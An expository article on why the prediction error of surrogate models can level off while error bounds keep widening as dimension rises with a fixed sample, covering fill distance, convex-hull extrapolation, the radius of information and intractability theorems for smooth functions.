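# The curse of dimensionality for a fixed sample: why prediction error levels off while error bounds keep widening

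## The question and the terms it needs

Many computer simulations in engineering and physics take hours or days per run, which limits how many runs people can do. Suppose an aerodynamics group has simulated the airflow around several thousand wing cross-sections. Each row of its data table contains the numbers that describe one shape and the lift-to-drag ratio that the simulation produced. The group has used up its computing time, and a designer now wants the ratio for a shape it never simulated.

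The usual remedy is a surrogate, a fast-running model fitted to sampled values of a function and then used in its place. The function here is the simulation, which turns a list of input numbers into one output number. Engineers use surrogates to search for good designs, control equipment, and work out how uncertainty in the inputs carries over to the output. Many recent surrogates are neural networks, and the field that builds them is called scientific machine learning. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, observe that the development of good modelling practice, which would give people grounds to trust these models, has lagged.

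How far predictions can be trusted depends partly on the number of inputs. A table of 5,000 rows that covers three input variables densely will hardly cover thirty at all. Theory and measurements seem at first to disagree about how much this sparsity harms the predictions.

### The prediction problem

Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, state the problem in a general form. A sample of size n consists of n training points, each a list of d numbers with one known output value, and d is called the dimension. The task is to predict the output at new inputs within some chosen region. Each new input is called a query point, written q, and the unknown quantity is f(q), where f is the true function. The training points may lie anywhere in the region, not only on a grid.

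An interpolating surrogate reproduces every training value exactly, while a regression model may miss some in exchange for a smoother fit. Smoothing makes sense when the values contain measurement noise, but there is less reason for it with a deterministic simulation, which returns the same output every time it receives the same input. Mathematicians have also derived strict error bounds for many interpolation methods, a practical advantage that Chang and colleagues build their work on. They cite newer results in which very large models that fit their training data exactly, or nearly so, often match the best known performance on standard benchmarks. These results go against older advice that a model which passes through every data point will overfit, meaning that it follows accidents of the sample.

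"Interpolation" can also mean predicting at a query inside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex region that contains them all). Predicting outside the hull is extrapolation, whatever the method. An interpolating surrogate can therefore extrapolate, and it often has to in high dimension.

Without some assumption about f, the table carries no information about any input that is missing from it, since f could take any value at all between two rows. A standard assumption, and a fairly weak one, is Lipschitz continuity. It requires a number L, the Lipschitz constant, such that for any two inputs x and y in the region

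|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. L is the steepest rate at which the function can change per unit of distance. If L is 2 and the nearest training point lies 0.3 away from the query with an output of 5, then f(q) must lie between 4.4 and 5.6.

The table cannot confirm a value of L. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope between any two rows, but a narrow spike between the rows could make it much larger. Some error bounds need a stronger assumption, such as a limit on how fast the slope of f can change, and the table cannot confirm that either.

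### Measured error and error bounds

The error of a surrogate at a query point q is the gap between its prediction and f(q), so measuring it requires knowing f(q). One common method is to hold back some rows of the table, fit the surrogate to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-back outputs. Another is to replace the simulation with a formula that quickly gives the true value at any input. Both methods measure the error only at the queries that were checked, not at the designer's new shape, where the surrogate is needed because the true value is unknown.

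An error bound is a number that the error cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Computing one does not require f(q). In the example above, a surrogate that predicts 5 has an error of at most 0.6 if L is 2, and the designer can know this before running the new shape. If L is really 10, the error may be as large as 3, so 0.6 is not a valid bound.

Suppose that L really is 2 and the true output at the query is 5.01. The measured error is then 0.01, and the bound is sixty times as large. The bound is still correct, because it has to cover every function that has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and agrees with the table, including functions that climb as steeply as the assumption allows all the way from the training point to the query. The simulation is only one of those functions, and it may be less steep. A method's worst-case error is the largest error it can make over all the functions that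 satisfy the assumptions. An error bound limits this worst-case error, while the measured error is the method's error on the simulation alone.

In practice the two are harder to separate, because the constants in a strict bound are seldom known. Chang and colleagues estimate some of them from the training data and use averages in place of extremes, which makes the bound computable and brings it closer to typical errors. They note that the actual error can exceed this relaxed bound, so it is useful but not a guarantee. A chart that labels it "bound" will not show the difference.

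### Bellman's phrase, and the question with n fixed

The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, while working on dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems stage by stage. In *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, Donoho (2000) recounts Bellman's argument that a grid with a spacing of one tenth on the unit cube has 10¹⁰ points in ten dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Optimising a function of a few dozen variables by trying every grid point is therefore infeasible, even on a crude grid. Bellman saw this as a reason to prefer dynamic programming to exhaustive enumeration.

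The same count applies to surrogates. Donoho writes that if a function of d variables is known only to be Lipschitz, approximating it to within ε everywhere takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations on a grid. Ignoring constant factors, an accuracy of one tenth takes a hundred evaluations with two variables, a hundred thousand with five and ten billion with ten. Donoho calls the mathematics obvious and finds the curse notable because it appears everywhere. In optimisation and numerical integration, the number of evaluations grows at the same rate.

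In this usual form, the curse describes how many samples are needed to keep accuracy constant as d rises. This is useful to someone who is still planning simulations, but the aerodynamics group has its n rows and will get no more. It needs to know how prediction accuracy changes when the same n rows have to cover more variables. On a grid, 10,000 runs allow a hundred settings for each of two variables, ten for each of four, and between two and three for each of ten. Because the sample size is fixed, accuracy has to fall as variables are added, but the sample-size calculation does not show how far it falls or whether it keeps falling without limit.

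Statisticians have encountered a more extreme form of the fixed-n situation. Donoho points out that classical theory assumed a fixed number of variables and a growing number of observations, whereas in modern data the number of variables may grow while the number of observations stays fixed. One of his examples is genetics, where researchers can measure a great many genes in the relatively few patients who have a given disease, so there are more variables than observations. The surrogates of interest here usually have thousands of training points and perhaps five to twenty inputs, so n is far larger than d. However, n is still smaller than the exponential count (1/ε)ᵈ.

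The difference matters because some functions need far fewer points than the exponential count. If f is linear, 21 well-placed points determine it exactly in twenty dimensions. Having few rows increases the error a surrogate could have, but its actual error depends on the function.

The question also doesn't specify which function to predict at each dimension d. A function of five variables and a function of twenty are different functions, so nobody can raise d and hold everything else constant. To plot error against dimension, an experimenter has to choose a family of functions, one for each d, and that choice can make the problem harder or easier as d grows. The scale of the outputs may change too, and an error of 0.1 is 1% of the range for outputs that range over 10 but half of it for outputs that range over 0.2.

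### Five surrogates

The simplest surrogate is the nearest-neighbour predictor, which returns the output recorded at the training point closest to the query. Given a Lipschitz constant L, its error bound is L times the distance between the query and that point, as in the example with 4.4 and 5.6.

With two input variables, Delaunay interpolation joins the training points into triangles and fits a plane through the three outputs at each triangle's corners. The prediction is the height of the plane at the query. In d dimensions, the triangles become simplices with d + 1 corners, and the prediction is a weighted average of the outputs at those corners. Of the many ways to divide the region into simplices, the Delaunay rule selects the one in which no training point lies inside the sphere through any simplex's corners. The method has no settings to tune. The full mesh grows exponentially with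 d, but Chang and colleagues use software that finds only the simplex containing the query, which keeps the method workable in moderately high dimension.

Radial basis function (RBF) interpolation gives each training point a function that depends only on the distance to that point. The surrogate is a weighted sum of these n functions, often with a simple trend added. Solving n linear equations gives the weights that make the sum match every training value. Chang and colleagues test a common choice, the thin-plate spline, which uses the function r² log r, where r is the distance, and a linear trend.

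A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions. The correlation between two outputs is strong when their inputs are close and falls to almost nothing as the inputs move apart. A parameter called the length scale sets how quickly it falls with distance. Given the training data, the model gives a mean and a variance at each query. The mean is the prediction, and in the interpolating version it has the same form as an RBF surrogate with bell-shaped functions. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean should contain f(q) about 95 per cent of the time if f is the kind of function the model describes.

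The fifth surrogate, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a basic neural network. It passes the inputs through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. With rectified linear units (ReLU), that function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear, like a Delaunay surrogate. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions close to the training values, and a network with almost no training error is in effect an interpolating surrogate. Training does not produce an error bound, however, and Chang and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using such networks where failure would have serious consequences.

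### A flat error and a rising bound

In a study later published in the *Journal of Computational Physics*, Chang and colleagues compared the last four of these surrogates on a test function with a known formula. When they held n at 8,192 and raised the dimension, the Delaunay surrogate's error levelled off while the computed bound kept rising. They attribute the rising bound to the greater uncertainty of high-dimensional settings. That is a reasonable explanation of the bound, but it doesn't explain why the error levelled off. If uncertainty grows with every added variable, we would expect the error to grow at least somewhat too.

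Someone who looks only at the measured error may conclude that adding variables past a certain number doesn't make the surrogate any worse, while someone who looks only at the error bound may conclude that it keeps getting worse without limit. These conclusions lead to different decisions about whether to add an input to a model and whether to trust the model afterwards.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they differ in how widely they apply. Geometry gives the distance from a query to the nearest training points, but the calculation does not involve f, so it cannot give the prediction error on its own. Worst-case theorems cover every function that meets an assumption and every possible method. Because they are so general, they do not establish whether a particular simulation is among the hard cases. A computable bound applies to one surrogate and one table, and it is only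 as reliable as the constants used to compute it.

In controlled experiments, the experimenter can measure the actual error because they wrote the function and know its value everywhere, but the results apply only to that function and the queries they chose. Statistical estimates such as the GP interval are available for any query on any table, but they depend on the assumptions of the probability model. Measurements on real data can show whether real inputs and functions use all d dimensions or whether the data lie near a surface with far fewer coordinates. Applied cases, such as the wing sections, have practical consequences, but so many things vary at once that the effect of dimension is hard to isolate.

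## How a fixed number of points thins out as dimension rises

The geometry of the training points depends only on their positions, so we can work it out before choosing a function to predict. Suppose 8,192 points, the sample size that Chang and colleagues held fixed, lie in the unit cube, where every input runs from 0 to 1. Their experiments used inputs from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance given here but changes nothing else.

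### Points per axis and the largest gap

A regular grid with k settings for each of d inputs has n = kᵈ points, so k = n^(1/d). For 8,192 points and ten inputs, k is about 2.5. Because 8,192 equals 2¹³, the sample could contain every combination of a low and a high setting for at most thirteen inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million such combinations, and 8,192 points cover fewer than one in a hundred of them.

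The same root determines how large a neighbourhood must be to contain any data. If the cube is divided into 8,192 equal smaller cubes, each has a side of 1/k, which is about 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.41 in ten and 0.64 in twenty. In twenty dimensions, a cube that holds one training point on average therefore spans 64% of the range of every input.

Few real samples are grids. The fill distance h describes the gaps in any arrangement: it is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training point. A lower limit on h follows from volumes. Put a ball of radius h around each training point. By the definition of h, the balls together cover the whole cube, so their volumes must add up to at least 1. If V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a ball of radius h has volume V_d · hᵈ, and therefore

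n · V_d · hᵈ ≥ 1, which gives h ≥ (n · V_d)^(−1/d).

Wenzel (2025), in *Sharp inverse statements for kernel interpolation*, gives the same bound for regions of any volume. The bound holds for every placement of the points, even a carefully chosen one.

The volume V_d is π^(d/2) divided by (d/2)! when d is even, and a similar formula covers odd d. In ten dimensions it is π⁵/120, or 2.55. Multiplying by 8,192 gives about 20,900. The tenth root of that is 2.70, and 1/2.70 is 0.37. In twenty dimensions V_d is only 0.026, and the same steps with a twentieth root give 0.77.

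| Dimension d | Points per axis, n^(1/d) | Lower bound on fill distance | Diagonal of the cube, √d | Bound as a share of the diagonal | Typical distance between two random points, √(d/6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5 | 0.006 | 1.41 | 0.4% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.12 | 2.24 | 5% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 3.16 | 12% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 4.47 | 17% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 23% | 4.08 |

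A gap of 2.3 is possible in a cube with sides of length 1 because Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences in all d inputs before taking the square root. Opposite corners are therefore √d apart, which is 10 in a hundred dimensions. In twenty dimensions, the largest ball that fits in the unit cube has radius one half and fills only about one forty-millionth of it. The balls around the training points need a much larger radius to cover the cube, and for 8,192 points the lower bound on that radius passes 1 at d = 28.

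For large d the bound approaches 0.24 · √d, so it grows without limit, while its share of the diagonal levels off at about 24%. Adding points has little effect at high d. Halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or about a million times as many in twenty dimensions. In a hundred dimensions, doubling the sample lowers the bound by less than 1%.

The lower bound is also optimistic, because it counts volume where balls overlap or stick out of the cube. At d = 100, most of each ball lies outside. A single point at the centre of the cube gives an upper bound, because it is within √d/2 of every point in the cube, or 5 when d is 100. The best arrangement of 8,192 points in a hundred dimensions therefore has a fill distance between 2.3 and 5.

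### Gaps between random points

Random points leave larger gaps than well-placed ones. Reznikov and Saff (2015) proved in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* that the expected fill distance of n random points is of order (log n / n)^(1/d) for a wide class of regions that includes the cube. The best possible order is n^(−1/d), so random placement increases the order by a factor of (log n)^(1/d).

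The logarithm arises because some cells stay empty by chance. If we divide the cube into cells of volume v, a given cell stays empty with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nv). When v is 1/n, so that each cell contains one point on average, about 37% of the cells are empty. There are 1/v cells, and the expected number of empty ones drops below one only when nv is about log n. The cell volume must therefore be about (log n)/n for every cell to be likely to contain a point, and taking the d-th root turns this volume into a length.

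With 8,192 points the natural logarithm is 9.0, so the extra factor is 3.0 in two dimensions, 1.25 in ten and 1.12 in twenty. These factors suggest that careful placement gains little in high dimension, but they are only a rough guide because the theorem describes what happens as n grows with d fixed. In twenty dimensions, 8,192 points are far too few for that limit to apply. Corners are a particular problem because a ball centred on one has only 1/2ᵈ of its volume inside the cube, so random points rarely land nearby.

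### Distances become alike

Fill distance is measured at the worst query, and most queries are closer to the data. For two random points in the cube, the squared difference in a single input averages 1/6. Summing over d inputs gives a mean squared distance of d/6 and a typical distance of √(d/6).

The standard deviation of the squared distance grows like √d, more slowly than its mean, which grows like d. This is because the squared difference in one input has a variance of 7/180, and variances of independent quantities add. The standard deviation of the distance itself stays at about 0.24 whatever the dimension, so typical distances are 1.83 give or take 0.24 in twenty dimensions, and 4.08 give or take 0.24 in a hundred. The differences between distances stay about the same size but become small relative to the distances themselves, an effect mathematicians call concentration of distances.

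A query's distance from the training points still depends on its position. The typical distance to a random point is √(d/12) from the centre of the cube and √(d/3), twice as far, from a corner. An experimenter who places all the queries near the centre tests the surrogate where the training points are closest.

In high dimensions, even the nearest point is far away. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a simulation with 10,000 random points in the 50-dimensional unit cube. The median distance from a random query to its nearest point was 1.97, more than two thirds of the average distance between two points, which was 2.87. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) calls this the "empty space paradox" and proves that the distance to the nearest point approaches the typical distance for all but an exponentially small share of queries.

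The best-known theorem on the subject comes from database research on finding the stored item most similar to a query. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) considered a fixed number n of points drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them. They assumed that the variance of the distance from the query to a point, divided by the square of the mean distance, tends to zero as the dimension d rises. Then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest tends to 1. This follows because each distance, divided by the mean, converges to 1. Since n is fixed, the largest and smallest of these n ratios also converge to 1, and so does the ratio between them.

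The inputs need not be independent. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every input is correlated with every other and the theorem still applies. They also describe cases where it fails: when all the inputs are equal, so that the points lie on a line; when the data lie on a plane inside the larger space; and when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

The theorem gives no rate, so the paper also reports simulations with a million points and 1,000 queries. With one uniformly distributed input, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten inputs the ratio was about a million times smaller, and with twenty it was only 4. The ratio would be even lower for a sample of 8,192, because the nearest point is farther away when there are fewer points.

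The sample size n does not have to be fixed for distances to become alike. Giannella (2009), in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, considered points in the unit cube whose density does not become too concentrated as d rises. Their distances still become alike if n grows with d, as long as it grows more slowly than any exponential. If n exceeds [4(1 + ε)]ᵈ, contrast survives for most queries. Both results describe a limit and don't give exact thresholds, but they give a sense of scale, since 4ᵈ is 4,096 in six dimensions and about a trillion in twenty.

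Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, point out that the original paper, despite its title, showed when the nearest neighbour is not meaningful. They prove the converse, that in a large enough sample the contrast between near and far points does not vanish if the relative variance does not tend to zero. They apply this to data in which hidden factors drive many measured inputs, with some noise added. Distances keep their contrast as long as the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the noise. This depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated, and the number of hidden factors does not have to be small, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

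*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) compares the nearest point with the average point rather than the farthest, which is an extreme case, and finds that this contrast also vanishes under the same condition. For clustered data, *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) notes that finding the nearest cluster remains meaningful even where finding the nearest point within it may not be.

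These exceptions seldom help with a designed set of simulations. People who plan simulation runs usually spread the inputs evenly and independently over their ranges, which causes distances to concentrate. Collected data, such as existing wing shapes, may have the correlations that prevent this.

### Convex hulls and extrapolation

Sparsity also leaves more queries outside the convex hull of the training points, where every prediction is an extrapolation. To measure how often this happens, Chang and colleagues generated between 256 and 16,384 training points in cubes of 2, 5, 8 and 11 dimensions, using a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. For each combination, they drew 1,024 test points uniformly from the same cube and checked whether each lay inside the hull. In eleven dimensions, the hull of 16,384 training points contained only about 30% of the test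 points. They judge that from around eight dimensions, collecting more data becomes an impractical way to avoid extrapolation.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun claim more generally that above about a hundred dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of any dataset of realistic size. They quote a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the 2021 paper states it, the chance that the hull contains a new point tends to zero as the dimension d rises if the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, and tends to one if it has more. In a hundred dimensions, this threshold is about 10¹³ points.

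The exponential requirement is right, but the threshold is too low for this purpose, as a short argument shows. Let the training points x₁, …, xₙ lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let y be any point in their convex hull. Then y is a weighted average of the training points, so y · y is the same weighted average of the products xᵢ · y. At least one training point must then satisfy xᵢ · y ≥ y · y, which means that y lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ. Each of these smaller balls has a radius of at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2ᵈ of the large ball's. The n smaller balls together cover the hull, so the hull fills at most n/2ᵈ of the large ball.

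In twenty dimensions, 8,192 points therefore enclose less than 0.8% of the ball, and enclosing half of it would take more than 500,000. The smaller rate, 2^(d/2), applies to whether any training point lies inside the hull of the others. Each of the n points has at most an n/2ᵈ chance of being enclosed, so the expected number of enclosed points is at most n²/2ᵈ, which stays below one until n reaches 2^(d/2). Correcting the threshold strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, since extrapolation is even more common than their formula implies.

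They also tested photographs. A neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, turns each picture into 512 numbers called features. When they kept ten of these features, chosen at random, the hull of a million training images contained 90% of the test images. With twenty features it contained 26%, and with thirty only 1%.

They conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model will predict, since image classifiers perform very well on such test images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even when training and test points come from the same distribution, because the volume of a high-dimensional region lies mostly near its boundary.

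Most responses to the claim accept the geometry and look for a better measure. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited". A yes-or-no test treats a query just outside the hull the same as one very far away. The same problem arises when an optimiser has to stay where a fitted model can be trusted. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says the hull may be too conservative for this and discusses an enlarged version. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that once d exceeds n, the hull almost never contains a new point, so computing it is no use.

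Queries outside the hull can also be very close to the data. Balestriero and colleagues drew points from a curve that bends through all d dimensions. A large enough sample leaves only small gaps along such a curve, but they found that the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a bending curve can need all d dimensions.

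Conversely, a query inside the hull can be far from every training point. In thirteen dimensions, 8,192 points are just enough to put one at every corner of the cube. Their hull is then the entire cube, so no query in it requires extrapolation. Yet the centre is 1.8 away from every training point, while two random points in the cube are typically about 1.5 apart.

### What distances leave out

None of these calculations uses the function, so a sample has the same fill distance whether the output is constant or oscillates between neighbouring points. Euclidean distance also weights every input equally, whether or not it affects the output. For a sample of 8,192 rows with five inputs, adding fifteen inputs that have no effect on the output raises the lower bound on the fill distance from 0.12 to 0.77, although the function is no harder to approximate. Some surrogates can learn to ignore the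 extra inputs, but one that relies on plain distance to the training points cannot.

Even the scale of each input is a choice. If an engineer rescales one input to run from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, gaps along that input contribute almost nothing to any distance, although the simulation and its outputs are unchanged. However, the steepest slope along that input becomes ten times larger, so rescaling can shift the difficulty from the distances to the Lipschitz constant.

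## What no method can guarantee from a fixed number of samples

We can translate the distance from a query to the data into a possible error only if we assume something about the function. If we assume a Lipschitz constant, we can calculate the best error guarantee any method could give from a given set of training points.

A method, for this purpose, is any rule that takes the n training outputs and returns a prediction at every query. Delaunay surrogates and trained networks both qualify. Each method has a worst-case error over the functions that satisfy the assumptions, and the smallest of these worst-case errors is the radius of information of the training points:

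radius = min over all methods ( max over all functions f ( error of the method on f ) ).

Unless stated otherwise, the error on f is the largest error at any query, though it can also be an average over queries. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of what sampling can achieve, treats prior knowledge and a class of functions as the same thing. Anything known about a function before sampling limits which functions it could be, and those functions form the class.

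### Two envelopes and their midpoint

Suppose f has a known Lipschitz constant L. A training point xᵢ with output yᵢ limits f(q) to values within L · ‖q − xᵢ‖ of yᵢ. All n limits apply at once, so f(q) lies between

lower(q) = max over i of ( yᵢ − L · ‖q − xᵢ‖ ) and
upper(q) = min over i of ( yᵢ + L · ‖q − xᵢ‖ ).

As functions of q, these two envelopes pass through every training value and are never steeper than L. Either one could therefore be the true function, so no narrower range would be valid.

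In the earlier example, L was 2 and a training point 0.3 away had an output of 5, which put f(q) between 4.4 and 5.6. A second training point on the opposite side, 0.4 away with an output of 6, puts f(q) between 5.2 and 6.8, so together the points limit f(q) to between 5.2 and 5.6. Predicting the midpoint, 5.4, gives an error of at most 0.2, and any other prediction could be off by more. The nearest-neighbour prediction of 5 could be off by 0.6.

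The midpoint of the envelopes is therefore the best prediction for any table. Its largest possible error is half the gap between them. This error is at most L times the distance from q to the nearest training point, because f(q) can't differ from the value at that point by more than that.

### A function that is zero at every sample

To show that no method can do better in the worst case, let f₀(x) be L times the distance from x to its nearest training point. This function is never steeper than L, so it satisfies the assumption, and it equals zero at every training point. The same is true of −f₀, so both functions produce the same table of n zeros.

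Any method must return the same prediction for f₀ and −f₀, since it receives the same table for both. At a query where f₀ is 0.6, the true value could be 0.6 or −0.6. A prediction of 0 is off by 0.6 either way, and any other prediction is off by more than 0.6 for one of the two functions. Mathematicians call f₀ a fooling function.

The largest value of f₀ is L · h, where h is the fill distance. No method can have a worst-case error smaller than L · h, and the midpoint method achieves this value, so it is the radius of information. Multiplying the previous section's lower limits on fill distance by L therefore gives lower limits on the error that any method can guarantee.

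The nearest-neighbour predictor also has a worst-case error of L · h, and no method has a smaller one. The midpoint method does better only when the outputs in the table narrow the gap, which they do least when they are all zero.

Krieg and Ullrich add that any other surrogate that matches the table and satisfies the assumption has at most twice the smallest possible worst-case error. For Lipschitz functions, this is because the surrogate and f both lie between the envelopes, so they differ by at most the full gap. A surrogate that is steeper than L somewhere between the training points may leave the envelopes, so this bound does not cover it.

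### The exact value

Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *On the Power of Random Information*, calculate the radius exactly in one setting. They measure the distance between two points by the largest difference in any single input, and they make the unit cube periodic by joining its opposite faces, so that inputs of 0.99 and 0.01 are only 0.02 apart. If L is 1 and n = mᵈ for some whole number m, the best placement of the points gives

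radius = ½ · n^(−1/d).

The proof uses the volume argument from the previous section, with cubes of volume (2r)ᵈ instead of balls. To cover the region, n · (2r)ᵈ must be at least 1, so r must be at least ½ · n^(−1/d). Cubes centred on a regular grid with m points per axis cover the region without overlapping, so the grid achieves this minimum radius. A grid of cell centres gives the same radius on an ordinary cube, whose faces aren't joined.

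For 8,192 (2¹³) points, the formula is exact at d = 13, where the radius is 0.25. In most other dimensions, 8,192 points can't form a complete grid, so the formula gives only a lower limit on the radius and a guide to its size.

| Dimension d | Lower limit, distance by largest difference | Lower limit, Euclidean distance | Factor by which n must grow to halve either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.006 | 4 |
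| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.77 | about a million |
| 100 | 0.46 | 2.3 | about 10³⁰ |

As the dimension d grows, the guaranteed error approaches 1/2 if we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. A single sample at the centre of the cube already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. In a hundred dimensions, the other 8,191 samples can lower the guaranteed error from 0.50 to 0.46 at best. If we use Euclidean distance instead, with L still equal to 1, the guaranteed error grows without limit, like the square root of d.

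The two columns describe different families of functions. With a constant of 1 measured by largest difference, the family includes the mean of the inputs, (x₁ + … + x_d)/d, whose outputs run from 0 to 1 for every d. No function in that family can vary by more than 1 over the cube. With a constant of 1 measured by Euclidean distance, the family also includes (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, whose outputs run from 0 to √d, or about 4.5 in twenty dimensions. The guaranteed error grows with the range of the permitted functions, so whether a worst-case bound levels off depends partly on which distance defines the limit on slope.

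Averaging the error over queries hardly changes the result in high dimension. According to Hinrichs and colleagues' formula, the smallest possible worst-case average error on a grid is d/(d + 1) times the radius given above. This factor is two thirds in two dimensions and 95% in twenty, where most of a cell's volume lies close to its boundary.

They also give an exact formula for random training points. A random point misses the cube of side 2t around a query with probability 1 − (2t)ᵈ, and all n points miss it with probability (1 − (2t)ᵈ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities over t from 0 to 1/2 gives the expected distance from the query to the nearest point, which is also the expected radius for the average error:

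½ · n! / [ (1/d + 1)(1/d + 2) ⋯ (1/d + n) ].

With 8,192 points, this is at most 33% above the best possible value in two dimensions and at most 2% above it in twenty. For the largest error, the logarithmic factor in the fill distance of random points also applies.

The aerodynamics group would need 8.6 billion simulations instead of 8,192 to halve a guaranteed error of 0.32 in twenty dimensions. Doubling its sample to 16,384 would lower the guaranteed error to 0.31.

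### Smoothness does not remove the problem

The fooling function f₀ has sharp kinks, but a simulation's output may not, and smoothness helps in any fixed dimension. If f has s derivatives with fixed limits on their size, the best worst-case error falls like n^(−s/d) instead of n^(−1/d). With twenty inputs and twenty derivatives, it falls like 1/n.

Such rates apply as n grows with d fixed, and they omit a constant that may depend on d. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about a classical rate that Bakhvalov proved in 1959. The rate gives the number of samples needed as the required accuracy becomes finer, but the paper calls it useless when the accuracy is fixed and the dimension grows.

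Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, answer this question for an extremely smooth class. It contains every function on the unit cube that has derivatives of all orders and whose values and partial derivatives all stay between −1 and 1. The initial error is the smallest worst-case error achievable with no samples. For this class it is 1, achieved by predicting 0 everywhere, because the constants 1 and −1 both belong to the class. For Lipschitz functions the initial error is infinite because they can take any constant value, so the earlier comparison used one sample instead of none.

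They prove that the smallest possible worst-case error is still exactly 1 for every n below 2^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. At d = 28 this threshold is 16,384, so with 28 or more inputs, no method can use 8,192 samples to guarantee a smaller error than predicting 0 everywhere. In each fixed dimension, the error eventually falls faster than any power of 1/n, but this fast decline begins only after a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

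The proof is easiest on the cube where each input runs from −1 to 1. Consider functions that are linear in each input separately, such as a + bx + cy + exy with two inputs. With d inputs, such a function has 2ᵈ coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at a training point gives one linear equation in those coefficients. With fewer than 2ᵈ training points, there are fewer equations than coefficients, so some function that isn't zero everywhere satisfies them all. Multiplying it by a suitable number makes its largest absolute value on the cube equal to 1.

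We still need to check that no derivative exceeds 1. With one input, the largest absolute value of a + bx between −1 and 1 is |a| + |b|, which is at least the slope |b|. Applying this to each input in turn shows that no partial derivative exceeds the function's largest absolute value, which is 1. The function and its negative therefore both belong to the class. Both produce a table of zeros, so every method has an error of at least 1 on one of them.

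For example, suppose there are samples at every corner of the cube except the one where all inputs are 1. The product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over all d inputs is smooth, and it equals zero at every sampled corner and 1 at the missing one.

On the unit cube, a function's slope can exceed its largest absolute value. For example, x − ½ has a slope of 1 but stays between −½ and ½. Novak and Woźniakowski avoid this problem by adding the inputs in pairs. A sum such as x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2, which is a long enough range. The exponent in the theorem comes from the number of such sums, ⌊d/2⌋.

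The threshold therefore depends on the range of the inputs. If they run from −1 to 1, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments, while the limits on the derivatives stay at 1, the threshold is 2ᵈ, so 8,192 samples are too few when d is 14 or more. Limiting the slope to 1 is a weaker assumption here because the function can change twice as much over a range of length 2 as over a range of length 1.

Choosing each new training point based on earlier outputs does not help, and neither does taking other kinds of measurements, such as slopes or regional averages. Novak and Woźniakowski show that the same limit holds for any n numbers that depend continuously on f.

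The theorem depends on judging a method by its error at the worst query. Krieg and Ullrich report a corresponding result by Weimar for root-mean-square error over the cube, with derivatives limited in the same averaged sense. That result requires fewer than 2^⌊d/24⌋ samples, so with 8,192 samples it applies only from d = 336. It leaves open whether the root-mean-square error also stays at its initial value in lower dimensions.

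With only finitely many derivatives, the required sample grows even faster. Krieg (2019), in *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems*, considers functions whose derivatives up to a fixed even order lie between −1 and 1. He shows that the number of samples needed to keep the largest error below a fixed, small enough level grows like (c√d)ᵈ, where c does not depend on d. The exact definition of smoothness also matters. Krieg and Ullrich mention a class of infinitely smooth functions, with a different limit on the derivatives, that escapes the curse.

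### Noisy outputs

The results so far assume exact outputs. When they contain random noise, a method has to average the noise away as well as fill the gaps. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, and again Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the best possible rate. For a function with p derivatives, the error falls like

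n^(−p/(2p + d)),

with an extra logarithmic factor if the criterion is the largest error over a region. Without noise, the corresponding rate is n^(−p/d).

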